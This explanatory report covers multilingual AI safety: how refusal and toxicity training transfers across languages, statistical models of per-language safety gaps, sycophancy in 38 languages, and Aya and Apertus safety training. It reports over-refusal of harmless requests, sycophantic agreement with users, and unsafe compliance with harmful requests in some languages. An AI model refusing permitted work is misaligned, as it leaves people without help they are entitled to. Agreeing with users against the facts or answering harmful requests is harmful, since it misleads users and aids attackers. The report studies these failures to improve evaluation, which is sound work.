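Local knowledge matters for harmless requests too. Yong and colleagues point out that people in South-East Asia use "banana" to insult someone of Asian descent whom they see as having adopted Western values. They also cite a vulgar Chinese word that can be an obscenity or praise for exceptional talent. A model without this knowledge could miss the insult or refuse to repeat the praise.

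Local harms cause a problem for gap targets. To compare a model's scores in Hindi and English, testers need equivalent requests in both languages. Requests that native speakers write independently may differ in severity, so Aakanksha and colleagues also translated their English requests into the other languages. But a translated test covers the harms that English speakers thought of, including some specific to English-speaking countries, and leaves out those that only Hindi speakers would recognise. A small gap on such a test is good evidence about global harms but poor evidence about local ones.

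Neuwinger and colleagues found evidence that translated tests miss some failures. They compared translated requests with versions that named real groups or institutions from the local culture but were otherwise worded the same. The two versions got unsafe answers about equally often, but of the harmful requests that succeeded in either version, only 40% to 45% succeeded in both. Two tests can give nearly the same score while finding different failures, so a developer who meets the target on one shouldn't assume the model would meet it on the other.

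A developer could reasonably set the same minimum standard for global harms in every language and write separate requirements for local harms with people who know the place. But a developer might lower the requirement in a language because its model does badly there, then describe the lower standard as respect for cultural difference. Cultural difference doesn't excuse low scores on global harms.

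A safety requirement for a language such as Spanish can't reflect differences between the places where people speak it. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico City live under different laws and may take offence at different things. The Frontier Model Forum gives the more serious example of an answer about biological materials, which may be low-risk in a country that controls access to them but a real help to an attacker in one that doesn't.

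### Whether a model should behave the same in every language

A model's behavior includes how politely it disagrees with people and how readily it warns them, as well as whether it refuses harmful requests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported how these habits vary between languages in real use. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as giving advice, spread evenly over three versions of Claude and the 20 most common languages on its website. Claude then labelled which of 339 values, such as warmth or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. The team reduced the values to four scales based on which ones tended to appear together, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

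| Scale | Where Claude leaned most each way |
|---|---|
| deference or caution | deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| warmth or rigour | warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| depth or brevity | depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| candour or execution (admitting uncertainty or giving a polished, confident answer) | candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

The differences were largest on the scales for warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution, and smaller on deference versus caution, the scale closest to safety. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study covered subjective tasks and didn't measure how often Claude refused harmful requests. The four scales also account for only about 15% of the variation in values, which is why The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes the method's explanatory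 power as limited.

Anthropic doesn't know the cause, but suggests that Claude may learn consistent values better in languages with more training data. The kind of text may also matter, since one language's data may contain more professional writing than another's.

The strongest argument for uniform behaviour is that people should get equally good help. In Anthropic's example, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker show Claude the same business plan. Claude may encourage the Hindi speaker and criticise the plan to the Russian speaker, leaving them with different ideas of how good it is. If the plan has a serious flaw, the Hindi speaker is worse off. Anthropic writes that Claude's values vary between languages "in ways we didn't deliberately choose". A single standard would also be easier to write down and test.

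The argument against a single standard is that it would probably be an English one. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), by a product manager who builds multilingual AI products, argues that imposing English-style rigour on every language would also be a bias, and arguably a worse one. Some of the warmth in Hindi and the deference in Arabic may reflect how people expect to talk to each other in those languages. But she thinks some of the variation almost certainly comes from whatever text developers happened to collect, and that only people who know each language and market can tell the two apart.

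The disagreement depends largely on what speakers of each language want, and Anthropic hasn't yet asked them. It has measured the values Claude expresses but not how they affect users, and says it could interview users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions.

Developers could separate tone from substance with a target that requires the model to mention the same serious problems in every language but lets the phrasing vary. A Hindi answer, for example, can be warm and still point out that a business plan has no customers. Testers could check whether the model meets the target by submitting the same flawed plan in each language and counting the flaws it mentions.

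## How far safety training in one language carries over to others

A developer who starts safety training in English and adds other languages later relies on cross-language transfer, in which behaviour taught in one language also appears in others. If English refusal training also led a model to decline harmful requests in Hausa and Khmer, speakers of those languages would lose little by waiting for safety training in their own. Otherwise, they get a model that can talk to them before it is safe for them. How much carries over depends on the behaviour as well as the language, and some models are less safe in English than in other languages.

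### What could carry safety across, and what could block it

A model turns each sentence it reads into lists of numbers called activations. Multilingual models tend to produce similar activations for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. Refusal training in English changes how the model responds to the activations that a harmful English request produces. If the Spanish version of the request produces nearly the same activations, the model should respond in nearly the same way.

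Stray passages of other languages that appear in English web text may help build this overlap, but there is little direct evidence that they do. To test this, researchers would have to train models on different amounts of stray text and compare how far the same safety training carries over to other languages.

The overlap is weaker for languages with little text. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and listed uneven coverage in the main training run among the leading causes of weak safety in these languages. They also blame a shortage of preference data from native speakers, who mark the better of two answers.

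Even if safety training transferred perfectly between languages, it would carry over only what the English examples taught. A model could learn from those examples to decline a request for help with a bombing in any language, but it wouldn't learn that the Filipino question about schooling the Badjao is hostile.

### Toxic text and refusals

The best early evidence for transfer concerns toxic text, such as threats and slurs. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six open models to avoid such text, using only English data. The data had 24,576 prompts, each with one toxic and one harmless continuation, and the training raised the probability of the harmless one. The researchers then had the models continue toxic openings in 17 languages, 25 times per opening, and scored the continuations with an automated toxicity detector.

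Toxicity fell in all 17 languages. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation dropped from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3, whose training text was mostly English, it dropped from 64.2% to 20.1%. The larger models improved less, probably because the team adjusted less than 2% of those models' parameters.

Li and colleagues also found why the training spread, at least in mGPT. Of its 196,608 neurons (units that respond to patterns in the activations), they identified 36 that made toxic words more likely, often in several languages at once. Turning them down directly, without training, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the detector's scale from 0 to 1. English training had much the same effect because it made these neurons respond less in every language.

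Transfer was strongest in languages that the model represented similarly to English. The team measured this similarity by how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's activations. The correlation between this accuracy and the fall in toxicity was 0.73. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and mGPT was trained on less text in these four than in the other 13. The toxicity detector didn't support any low-resource languages, so the study didn't test the languages where the overlap with English is probably weakest.

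Results for refusals were less encouraging. *All Languages Matter* (2023) used *XSafety*, a test in ten languages, and found some evidence that English safety training generalises, but still concluded that developers need to work on other languages directly. *The Language Barrier* (2024) translated a set of safety training examples and trained a model on them in different languages. Training in a high-resource language reduced harmful answers, but training in a low-resource language brought little or no improvement. This is a more serious problem than poor transfer, because the model hardly improved even in the language it was trained in. The models in both studies are now old.

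Refusals may carry over less than reductions in toxicity partly because the refusal studies included low-resource languages. But Li and colleagues note that earlier work also found limited transfer of refusals to Chinese, a high-resource language, so this can't be the whole explanation. The tasks also differ. A model can write less toxic text just by no longer favouring certain words, but to refuse a request it has to work out what the user wants, recognise that it is harmful and override its training in following instructions. A model that understands a language poorly could fail at any of these steps. Nobody has run both kinds of training on the same models and languages, so this explanation remains a guess.

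*MPO* (2025) measures the reward gap, or how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. It tests three models on 100 safety questions, machine-translated into each of six languages. The gap was significantly smaller in lower-resource languages, and it correlated to some extent with how often the model gave unsafe answers in each language. A small gap is easier to overturn, so a model could have learned the right preference in English and still act on it unreliably in Swahili.

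### A statistical model of the safety gap

If a model gives more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English, the model may be weak in Swahili, the Swahili prompts may be harder to handle safely, or a few bad translations may account for most of the difference. A raw failure rate can't separate these causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates them with item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that a student who took a harder exam isn't marked down for it. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as a correct one.

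The team used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness. Each of the resulting 61 configurations answered every prompt ten times, for about 1.9 million responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and on a sample of 300, its safe or unsafe labels matched those of human graders at least 93% of the time.

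The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Four quantities do most of the work:

- $\theta_j$ (theta) is the model's general robustness, whatever the language.
- $\beta_i$ (beta) is the difficulty of the prompt, measured in English.
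- $\gamma_L$ (gamma) is the difficulty of the language, the same for every prompt and every model.
- $\tau_{iL}$ (tau) is the gap specific to one prompt in one language, over and above what the other terms predict.

The formula has two more terms. Alpha measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Delta measures how much better or worse a model does in a language than expected from its general robustness. Gamma, tau and delta are zero in English, the reference language.

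As an invented example, suppose alpha is 1, delta is 0, a model's robustness is 2 and a prompt's difficulty is 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is 88%. In a language with a difficulty of 0.5, it falls to 82%. If the prompt also has a specific gap of 1.5 in that language, the chance falls to 50%. A developer who saw only the 50% might conclude that the model was bad at the language, although most of the drop came from the gap specific to that prompt.

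Gamma, the effect of the language, is hard to separate from tau, the gap for each prompt. If every Swahili prompt gets more unsafe answers, the formula could fit this as a language effect or as 315 separate gaps. The team therefore picked 40 prompts that behaved almost identically in all ten languages and held their gaps close to zero to fix the scale for the rest. They also used a statistical assumption that pushes most gaps towards zero unless there is clear evidence against this. They acknowledge that they chose the 40 by a rule of thumb.

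In one check relevant to transfer, they hid all the data for one language, fitted their model on the other nine, and predicted which answers in the hidden language would be safe. The predictions had an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.701 for predictions from each model's average safety alone. Much of what determines whether an answer is safe therefore seems to be common to all the languages. But AUC measures only how well the predictions rank answers by safety. It could be just as high if unsafe answers became twice as common in the hidden language, as long as the same prompts stayed hardest.

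Gaps on specific prompts were most widespread in the two languages with the fewest resources. After adjusting for the overall difficulty of each language, 44% of the prompts outside the 40 were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps more often involved physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than abstract ones, such as discrimination. The language and type of harm explain only 8.2% of the variation in the gaps, so developers can't predict where the gaps will be without testing individual prompts.

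Some apparent safety problems came from faults in the test. The largest gaps all came from a question about how to hot-wire a car, which the Bengali version mistranslates as how to warm one up. Answering the Bengali question as written would be harmless, yet only 43% of the answers counted as safe. The researchers found six severe mistranslations of this kind among the prompts with extreme gaps, but overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation. Native speakers also reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to US Social Security numbers.

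The study's second piece of evidence for a shared mechanism is that models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others, which suggests a single general tendency to refuse. This pattern was much clearer on MultiJail than on XSafety, where it only just passed the study's own threshold. Zhang and colleagues connect the finding with earlier research that traced refusal to one direction in a model's activations, including a 2026 paper whose title calls that direction universal across languages. If it is, refusal probably varies between languages because requests in some languages trigger it less reliably.

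### Models that do worst in English

The finding that attracted most attention reversed the older expectation that models are safer in English. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. GPT models fitted the older expectation, often doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

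The reversal was largest in Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the harmful requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that answer without reasoning first, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's reversal matters much less in practice, because only about 3% of its answers were unsafe across all ten languages.

The number 22 makes the pattern look broader than it is, because up to four configurations are the same model at different settings. When the team kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models did worst in English, which is nearly the same proportion.

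A model might look safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the question. The team checked this for Grok and found that only 2.2% of its answers in the three lowest-resource languages showed that it hadn't understood. Correcting for these answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point, and English was still at least 6 points worse.

The team didn't rule out over-refusal. MultiJail has no matching set of harmless requests, so a model that declined more requests of every kind in Bengali would look safer on it. This could matter, since the team rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless.

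Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, which another group had translated by machine, and again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53. They take this as evidence that MultiJail didn't cause the reversal. But eight Grok configurations dropped out of the group that did worst in English, and eight GPT configurations joined it. Some models therefore seem to do worst in English on any given test, but which ones do so depends partly on the test. Neuwinger and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.3, an open model, did worse on English originals than on translations independently supports the reversal.

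The team has no confirmed explanation for the reversal. They suggest that developers may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety. English speakers also wrote the prompts, which may work best in English as a result, but the team doubts this explanation because it should affect every model alike, and only some reversed. The reversal could still depend on both. Awkward translations could get vaguer answers from a model that tends to comply but make little difference to one that already refuses.

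Grok's versions without reasoning did better in Bengali than in English, so a developer who starts in English can't assume that the English score is the best case. This reversal doesn't show that English safety training transfers well, because those versions had the lowest general robustness of any group. They had little safety to transfer, and their English results were easy to beat.

### Agreement across 12 Indic languages

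Zhang and colleagues tested only one language from South Asia. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Odia and Urdu, which together have more than 1.2 billion speakers. They wrote 500 English prompts on topics such as caste, religion, politics and health, a quarter of them harmless, and native speakers translated them. Ten models produced 60,000 responses, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

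Their headline result is that the labels agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. With 500 prompts and 10 models, the calculation is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{10 \times 500}\sum_{m}\sum_{p} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y_{m,p,1} = y_{m,p,2} = \dots = y_{m,p,12}\,\big]$$

where $y_{m,p,l}$ is the label for model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$ in language $l$, and the bracket counts 1 if all 12 labels are identical and 0 otherwise. One different label out of 12 is enough to score zero.

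This measure is strict because small inconsistencies compound across languages. Suppose a model's answer gets its usual label 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others. All 12 labels would match for only about 12.3% of prompts, close to the reported figure. With three languages, the same model would score about 60%, so an agreement rate means little without the number of languages.

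Using four labels makes the agreement measure stricter still. If a model explains in Hindi why caste doesn't determine intelligence but declines the question in Odia, both responses are acceptable, yet the prompt counts as a disagreement. The judge's mistakes also lower the agreement rate. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 responses and found that 48 had the wrong label, some of them unsafe answers marked safe and others harmless answers marked unsafe. If errors were that common throughout the evaluation and occurred at random, even a perfectly consistent model would reach only about 22% agreement.

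Other measures in the same study are less alarming. Of the prompts that were harmful in English, 63.3% were labeled harmful in most of the languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also give each model a consistency score, from 58.0% for the small Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3, though they don't state the formula. Grok-3's lead doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, because they tested newer Grok versions and used only prompts meant to be harmful.

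The label counts include both refusals of harmless prompts and unsafe answers. Mistral refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, and about half of all answers from Alibaba's older Qwen 1.5 were unsafe. The models generally did better in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Every scored response was to a translated prompt, so the study measures how consistent the models are across the 12 languages, but not how much less safe they are in these languages than in English.

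### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

Besides refusal, developers train models in English to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of modest size for sycophancy in 38 languages. They used 33 topics, from diets to drug use, with 150 prompts per topic in each language.

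A typical prompt has a user who plans to evade taxes ask whether the model agrees that taxation is theft. The team wrote one reply that agrees and one that doesn't, and measured which of the two the model found more probable. Each reply gets the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})}{\text{number of tokens in the reply}}$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the whole reply after reading the prompt. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a longer reply from losing just because it is longer. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the agreeing reply scores higher. The model never has to write anything, so poor grammar in a low-resource language can't be mistaken for bad behaviour.

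The table gives the rates for 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource ones and five that are almost absent from instruction training: Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
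| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were more sycophantic in the almost absent languages than in the high-resource ones. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M showed almost no increase in the low-resource group. Sarvam-M's developer built it for Indian languages, and most of the low-resource group are languages of India or its neighbours. In the almost absent group, Sarvam-M's sycophancy rate nearly tripled. Targeted work limited the increase in the languages it covered, but this benefit didn't carry over to Khmer or Lao.

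Whatever caution the models had learned about safety-critical topics, such as illegal activity and revenge, didn't narrow the gap between languages. In Qwen 2.5, the gap between the high-resource and almost absent languages was 19.8 percentage points on these topics and 18.2 on neutral ones.

Shah and colleagues describe the models as colluding with users, a stronger claim than most of these numbers support. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would pick the agreeing one about half the time. Three of the models picked it 55% to 57% of the time in the almost absent languages, so confusion could explain much of this result. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the results on safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, where several models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time. Even so, the agreeing replies in the team's published examples repeat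 more of the user's words, which may be easier for a model to predict in a language it barely knows.

The team's explanation is tokenization. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy was higher in languages where the tokenizer splits each word into more pieces. They argue that the model understands a fragmented sentence less well, so its safety training doesn't take effect. They call the good results of Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M causal evidence for this, but those models differ from the others in their training data as well as their tokenizers. Zhang and colleagues found no link between the extra tokens in a translated prompt and the safety gap specific to that prompt, though their test wouldn't detect an effect that made a whole language harder for the model.

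Researchers could settle the question by training two models on the same text with different tokenizers. If Shah and colleagues are right, a model's safety in Khmer depends partly on its tokenizer, which is chosen at the design stage, and later refusal training could only partly make up for a poor choice.

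## Planning for languages at the start or adding them later

Some choices about languages are very hard to reverse. A developer usually keeps one tokenizer for the life of a model, but can repeat refusal training whenever new examples become available. How much a developer should plan at the start therefore depends on which choices it can correct later and how well the corrections work.

A design-stage choice is one the developer makes before the main training run. A later fix is any change after that run, including after release. Many developers include text in many languages from the start but leave most of the safety work in languages other than English for later, or never do it.

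### What a developer can still change after the main training run

A model learns everything in terms of its tokens, so replacing the tokenizer discards much of what the model learned in its main training run. A developer can add tokens for a neglected language later, but the model has to learn each new token from additional training text.

Choosing a tokenizer that treats languages more evenly can take little effort at the design stage. Before training Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the tokenizers of four existing models on text in 55 languages. They used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, as one way to compare how unevenly the number of tokens needed to encode text varied across languages. The tokenizer of Mistral's NeMo model had the lowest coefficient, so it was the fairest of the four by this measure. Its vocabulary was also half the size of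 Gemma 2's, which makes training more efficient. The team adopted it with small changes.

The mix of training text is easier to change. The Apertus team changed it several times during the main run, which they also extended from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. They could extend the run because their training schedule doesn't need a length fixed in advance, which also lets them resume training in future. In a small trial, the schedule did not worsen the model's predictions. A developer who expects to add languages later could use the same kind of schedule with very little downside.

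Decisions about the text of large languages can also affect small ones. For 20 high-resource languages, the team kept only the third of the web text that a classifier rated highest. The other languages had too little text to filter this way, so the team kept a random third of it to preserve each language's share of the mix. In the last two stages of the run, the team kept a tenth instead of a third. The languages with the least text were therefore trained on only a fraction of it at each stage, with no gain in quality.

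A developer who builds on someone else's model inherits the choices made when it was designed. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model that follows instructions in 101 languages. The team built it on mT5, an older model whose main training run had covered the same 101. Fluent speakers had written instruction examples in 65 languages, but the team left out the Wolof examples because mT5 didn't cover Wolof. They wanted to include more than 101 languages but found no base model of similar quality that did.

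### Later fixes and their limits

Refusal training changes the model, so it protects everyone who uses it, including people who download it, until someone trains the refusals away. But it does little in a language the model barely understands. According to Üstün and colleagues, *The Language Barrier* found that for low-resource languages it was more effective to continue training on ordinary text before doing the safety training. Making a model safer in such a language may therefore require improving its ability in that language first.

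Developers can also train one copy of a model for safety and another for general ability, then combine the two (model merging). In *Translating Safety*, a primer for policymakers, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) report that merging generally worked better in multilingual trials than training a single model on a mixture of both kinds of data, with gains in both safety and general performance.

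A guard model protects people only where the developer, or a company building on the main model, runs it. The Apertus team chose not to train their models to withstand deliberate attacks and left that job to filters in finished products, so someone who runs a model without those filters has no such protection. A guard model also makes mistakes, and the harmless requests it blocks add to those the main model refuses.

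Another option is to translate each request into English, run it through the English-trained model and filters, and translate the answer back. This extends English safety work to many languages at once, but it works only as well as the translation, which is usually worst in the languages that need the help. Peppin and colleagues warn that harmful test questions can lose their harmful intent or become meaningless in translation. In a product, the same errors would mean that the English filter checks a question the user never asked. Translation also can't supply local knowledge, such as the background to the Filipino question about the Badjao.

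The fixes that take the least work are product rules, such as a fixed instruction added to every request. Üstün and colleagues gave Aya an instruction, translated into each language, to check whether a request was harmful and decline if it was. Aya then declined 88% of harmful requests on average. The lowest rates were 72% in Scottish Gaelic and 77% in Hindi, so the instruction worked fairly evenly across languages.

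The instruction also made toxic text about 19% more likely when the team asked Aya to continue sentences about racial and gender groups, apparently because its list of bad things steered the model towards them. Earlier research had found that such instructions also increase refusals of harmless requests. The team concluded that a developer should add the instruction only to harmful requests, but that requires a way to recognise them beforehand, which is most of what the instruction was supposed to do.

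### Aya: safety training in 101 languages

Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, led the work on Aya. The team wanted safety work in as many languages as possible because earlier studies had found that models with safety training only in English often gave unsafe answers to the same requests in other languages.

Fluent speakers judged the answers Aya gave before its safety training to 120 harmful requests in each of English, Arabic and Hindi. They rated 89% or 90% of the answers harmful in each language. The Aya team also had GPT-4 judge answers in 11 languages. By this measure, the rate was lower in Zulu (65%) and Scottish Gaelic (71%), which the team attributed to Aya's weaker ability to write useful answers in those languages.

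Aya was no safer in English than in other languages because its developers had not trained it to refuse in any language. This suggests that, at least in older models, much of the safety gap between English and other languages arose because developers did their safety training mainly in English.

The team's method was safety context distillation, which teaches a model to behave as though it had received a safety instruction, without the instruction being there. It worked in four steps:

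1. The team collected harmful requests from two existing test sets and translated them by machine into the languages that the sets didn't cover, which gave 1,360 training requests per language.
2. They gave these requests, together with the translated safety instruction, to an early version of Aya.
3. They paired each refusal it wrote with the original request, leaving out the instruction.
4. They added these pairs to Aya's instruction training with a weight of 3% and trained a new model, Aya Safe.

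The early version already refused quite well when told to. The team suspected it had accidentally learned this from examples written by Command, another Cohere model, because its refusals often named Cohere as its maker.

Human raters judged between 4% and 11% of Aya Safe's answers harmful in the three languages they evaluated. When GPT-4 rated the answers, the harmful share averaged 5% for Aya Safe across the languages tested and 12% for the early version with the instruction. Training the model to refuse therefore worked better than repeating an instruction with every request, although the two averages come from different versions of the model.

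The safety training lowered scores on translation, summarising and other general tasks by 0.2 to 3.2 points. When people compared answers to 200 ordinary requests, they preferred the original Aya 36% of the time and Aya Safe 28% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest. Raters also found the refusals repetitive and very apologetic. The team read the answers in English and Turkish to look for over-refusal, and found one arguable case. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't establish an over-refusal rate, and nobody checked the low-resource languages this way.

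Üstün and colleagues report two further limits. All the harmful requests were first written in English, so the training taught the model an English-speaking view of what is harmful. The training also had little effect on toxic text in ordinary writing. When given harmless openings to continue in 14 languages, both Aya and Aya Safe had about an 8% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

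By the definitions above, all of this was a later fix, since mT5's main training run had finished years earlier. But the team planned the safety and instruction training together and covered all 101 languages in both.

### Apertus: filtering the text before training

The Apertus team moved part of the safety work to the design stage because they were publishing the model for anyone to download. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reason that anyone can undo an open model's safety training by training it further, so teaching the model to refuse requests gives no lasting protection if it has already learned something dangerous. The team therefore filtered the text before the main training run.

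To filter out toxic text, the team trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese) and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. Elsewhere, their report describes filtering in the 20 languages with the most text. Either way, they trained the model on about 1,800 of its 1,811 languages without a toxicity filter. The main obstacle seems to have been the small amount of text in these languages. A classifier also needs labelled examples, which few of them have.

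Even in English, the toxicity filter did not cover all the training text. The team skipped it for collections that other researchers had already selected for educational value, and one of these supplied all the English web text in the first stage of training.

The filter also only loosely fits the team's reasoning. Its training examples covered violence, abuse, and prejudice about race, gender, religion and disability. A calm technical text on making a poison contains none of these, so the filter would probably let it through. Removing hateful text may still make a model less likely to produce it, but that is a different benefit from keeping dangerous knowledge out.

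It is hard to tell whether the filter worked, because both Apertus models had it and there is no unfiltered version for comparison. Both scored 0.2 on an English test of toxic continuations, where lower is better, but 13 of the 18 other models tested, from many developers, also scored below 1.

Filtering could also make a model worse at recognising hateful text, because it has read less of it. The larger Apertus model scored 70.3 on a test of spotting implied hostility in English, while the models from Meta, Google and Alibaba scored between 84.0 and 87.4. But the smaller Apertus model scored 80.2 after training on similarly filtered text, so the filter alone can't explain the larger model's low score.

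The Apertus team also recognised that wide language coverage creates a risk, because a model that writes well in low-resource languages gives propagandists a new tool in places where they had few. They tested by hand for this and other high-risk uses and found nothing they thought justified delaying the release, but they admit that their safety tests didn't cover all the languages they trained on. Apertus is therefore a better example of planning early for language coverage than for safety.

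### Safety examples built from templates

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, later worked on a method for adding safety in many languages to finished models. Neuwinger and colleagues published the method in October 2026, along with the test results already described.

The process started with 2,500 harmful requests in English, 500 of which were set aside for testing. A language model turned each request into a template by replacing the harmful words with labelled blanks, translated the template into the other languages, and filled in the blanks in each language. Other models checked the results at each stage. In an invented example, a template might ask for a message encouraging people to join an organisation. A model should refuse if the blank is filled with an extremist group but help if it is filled with a football club, even though the rest of the wording is the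 same.

For a smaller set of examples that name real local groups and events, a model wrote a "cultural card" for each language that listed relevant organisations, events and ideas. The team reviewed the cards by hand for a few languages they knew and used another model to check the rest. Errors are therefore most likely to remain in the languages that the checking model handles worst.

The result was about 1.8 million checked requests in 44 languages, which the researchers used to train four open models of modest size. They first trained each model to imitate suitable refusals and helpful answers, mixed with ordinary instruction examples. Then they had the model write its own answers and trained it to prefer the better ones.

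The table gives percentage results before and after both steps on a separate test in 60 languages and on a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
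| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the successor model of the same name, which can also handle images and audio. Its main fault was over-refusal, which was most of what the training corrected.

The first training step produced most of the reduction in unsafe answers, but it raised over-refusal in three of the four models, from 2.7% to 28.4% in Olmo. The second step lowered over-refusal in every model, though Olmo still refused almost one harmless request in five. Stopping after the first step would have produced much safer but noticeably less useful models.

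The models also lost general ability. Maths scores fell by 7 to 16 points, and scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 5 to 8 points in every model except the older Apertus. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the ordinary instruction examples in their mix weren't good enough and that the first training step changed the models too much. If so, a better training recipe could avoid some of the loss. The final scores are still well below what most users would accept in exchange for a safety gain they may never notice.

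The training also helped in languages that were missing from it. The test had 60 languages and the training data 44, so at least 16 had no training examples, and the models improved about as much in those as in the others. The training and test requests came from different English originals, but the same process produced both, which may make the results look better than they should. On a set of requests written by people, the four models also became safer, although they had given few unsafe answers to begin with. On a multilingual test of toxic text, two models improved and two got worse. As with Aya's safety training, teaching the models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably make their ordinary writing less toxic.

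### The case for and against early planning

In a primer written at Cohere For AI, Peppin and colleagues recommend that developers address multilingual safety "throughout the model training lifecycle". Three of the six also worked on Aya. Most of the methods they describe are applied after the main training run, including Aya's safety training and model merging. For earlier stages they point to work by other groups, such as Meta's announcement of Llama 3, but give no evidence that this work made a model safer in any language. Their primer therefore gives good support for including many languages in every round of safety training, but much less for starting before the main run.

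The strongest reason to plan for languages before the training run is that some mistakes are very hard to undo. The clearest example would be a tokenizer that weakens safety training, as Shah and colleagues suspect some do. Comparing a few existing tokenizers may be enough to prevent this.

Another reason to plan for languages at the start applies mainly to open models. Someone who downloaded Apertus 8B in 2025 still has a model that gives unsafe answers to about one in ten of the test requests, regardless of what Neuwinger and colleagues have since done with a newer copy. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for all users at once, so it can leave more for later.

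One argument against broad early coverage is that languages share a model's limited capacity, so adding more to a model of fixed size eventually makes it worse at all of them. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Üstün and colleagues trained versions of Aya with 1.2, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters. Accuracy on a group of unfamiliar language tasks was 45.9% in the smallest and 73.9% in the largest, and they suspect that even 13 billion parameters was far too few for 101 languages. Current models are often much larger, so the argument is weaker for big developers, but not for anyone building a model to run on a phone.

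Waiting can also give developers better tools. In 2024, the Aya team translated many of their safety examples with software whose quality they doubted in some languages. The template study used a much stronger model from 2026 to write and translate its examples, then applied them to Apertus 8B, which had already been trained. A developer who wanted to finish all safety data before the main training run would have had to accept worse data or delay the run.

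Some safety work has to come later in any case, because language changes. Peppin and colleagues point out that people keep inventing new insults, and that keeping a model up to date by changing its parameters each time is slow and expensive. They developed Goodtriever, a method that steers a model away from toxic text by looking up stored examples. It matched the best methods of its time with less computing, and a developer can in principle add examples as usage changes.

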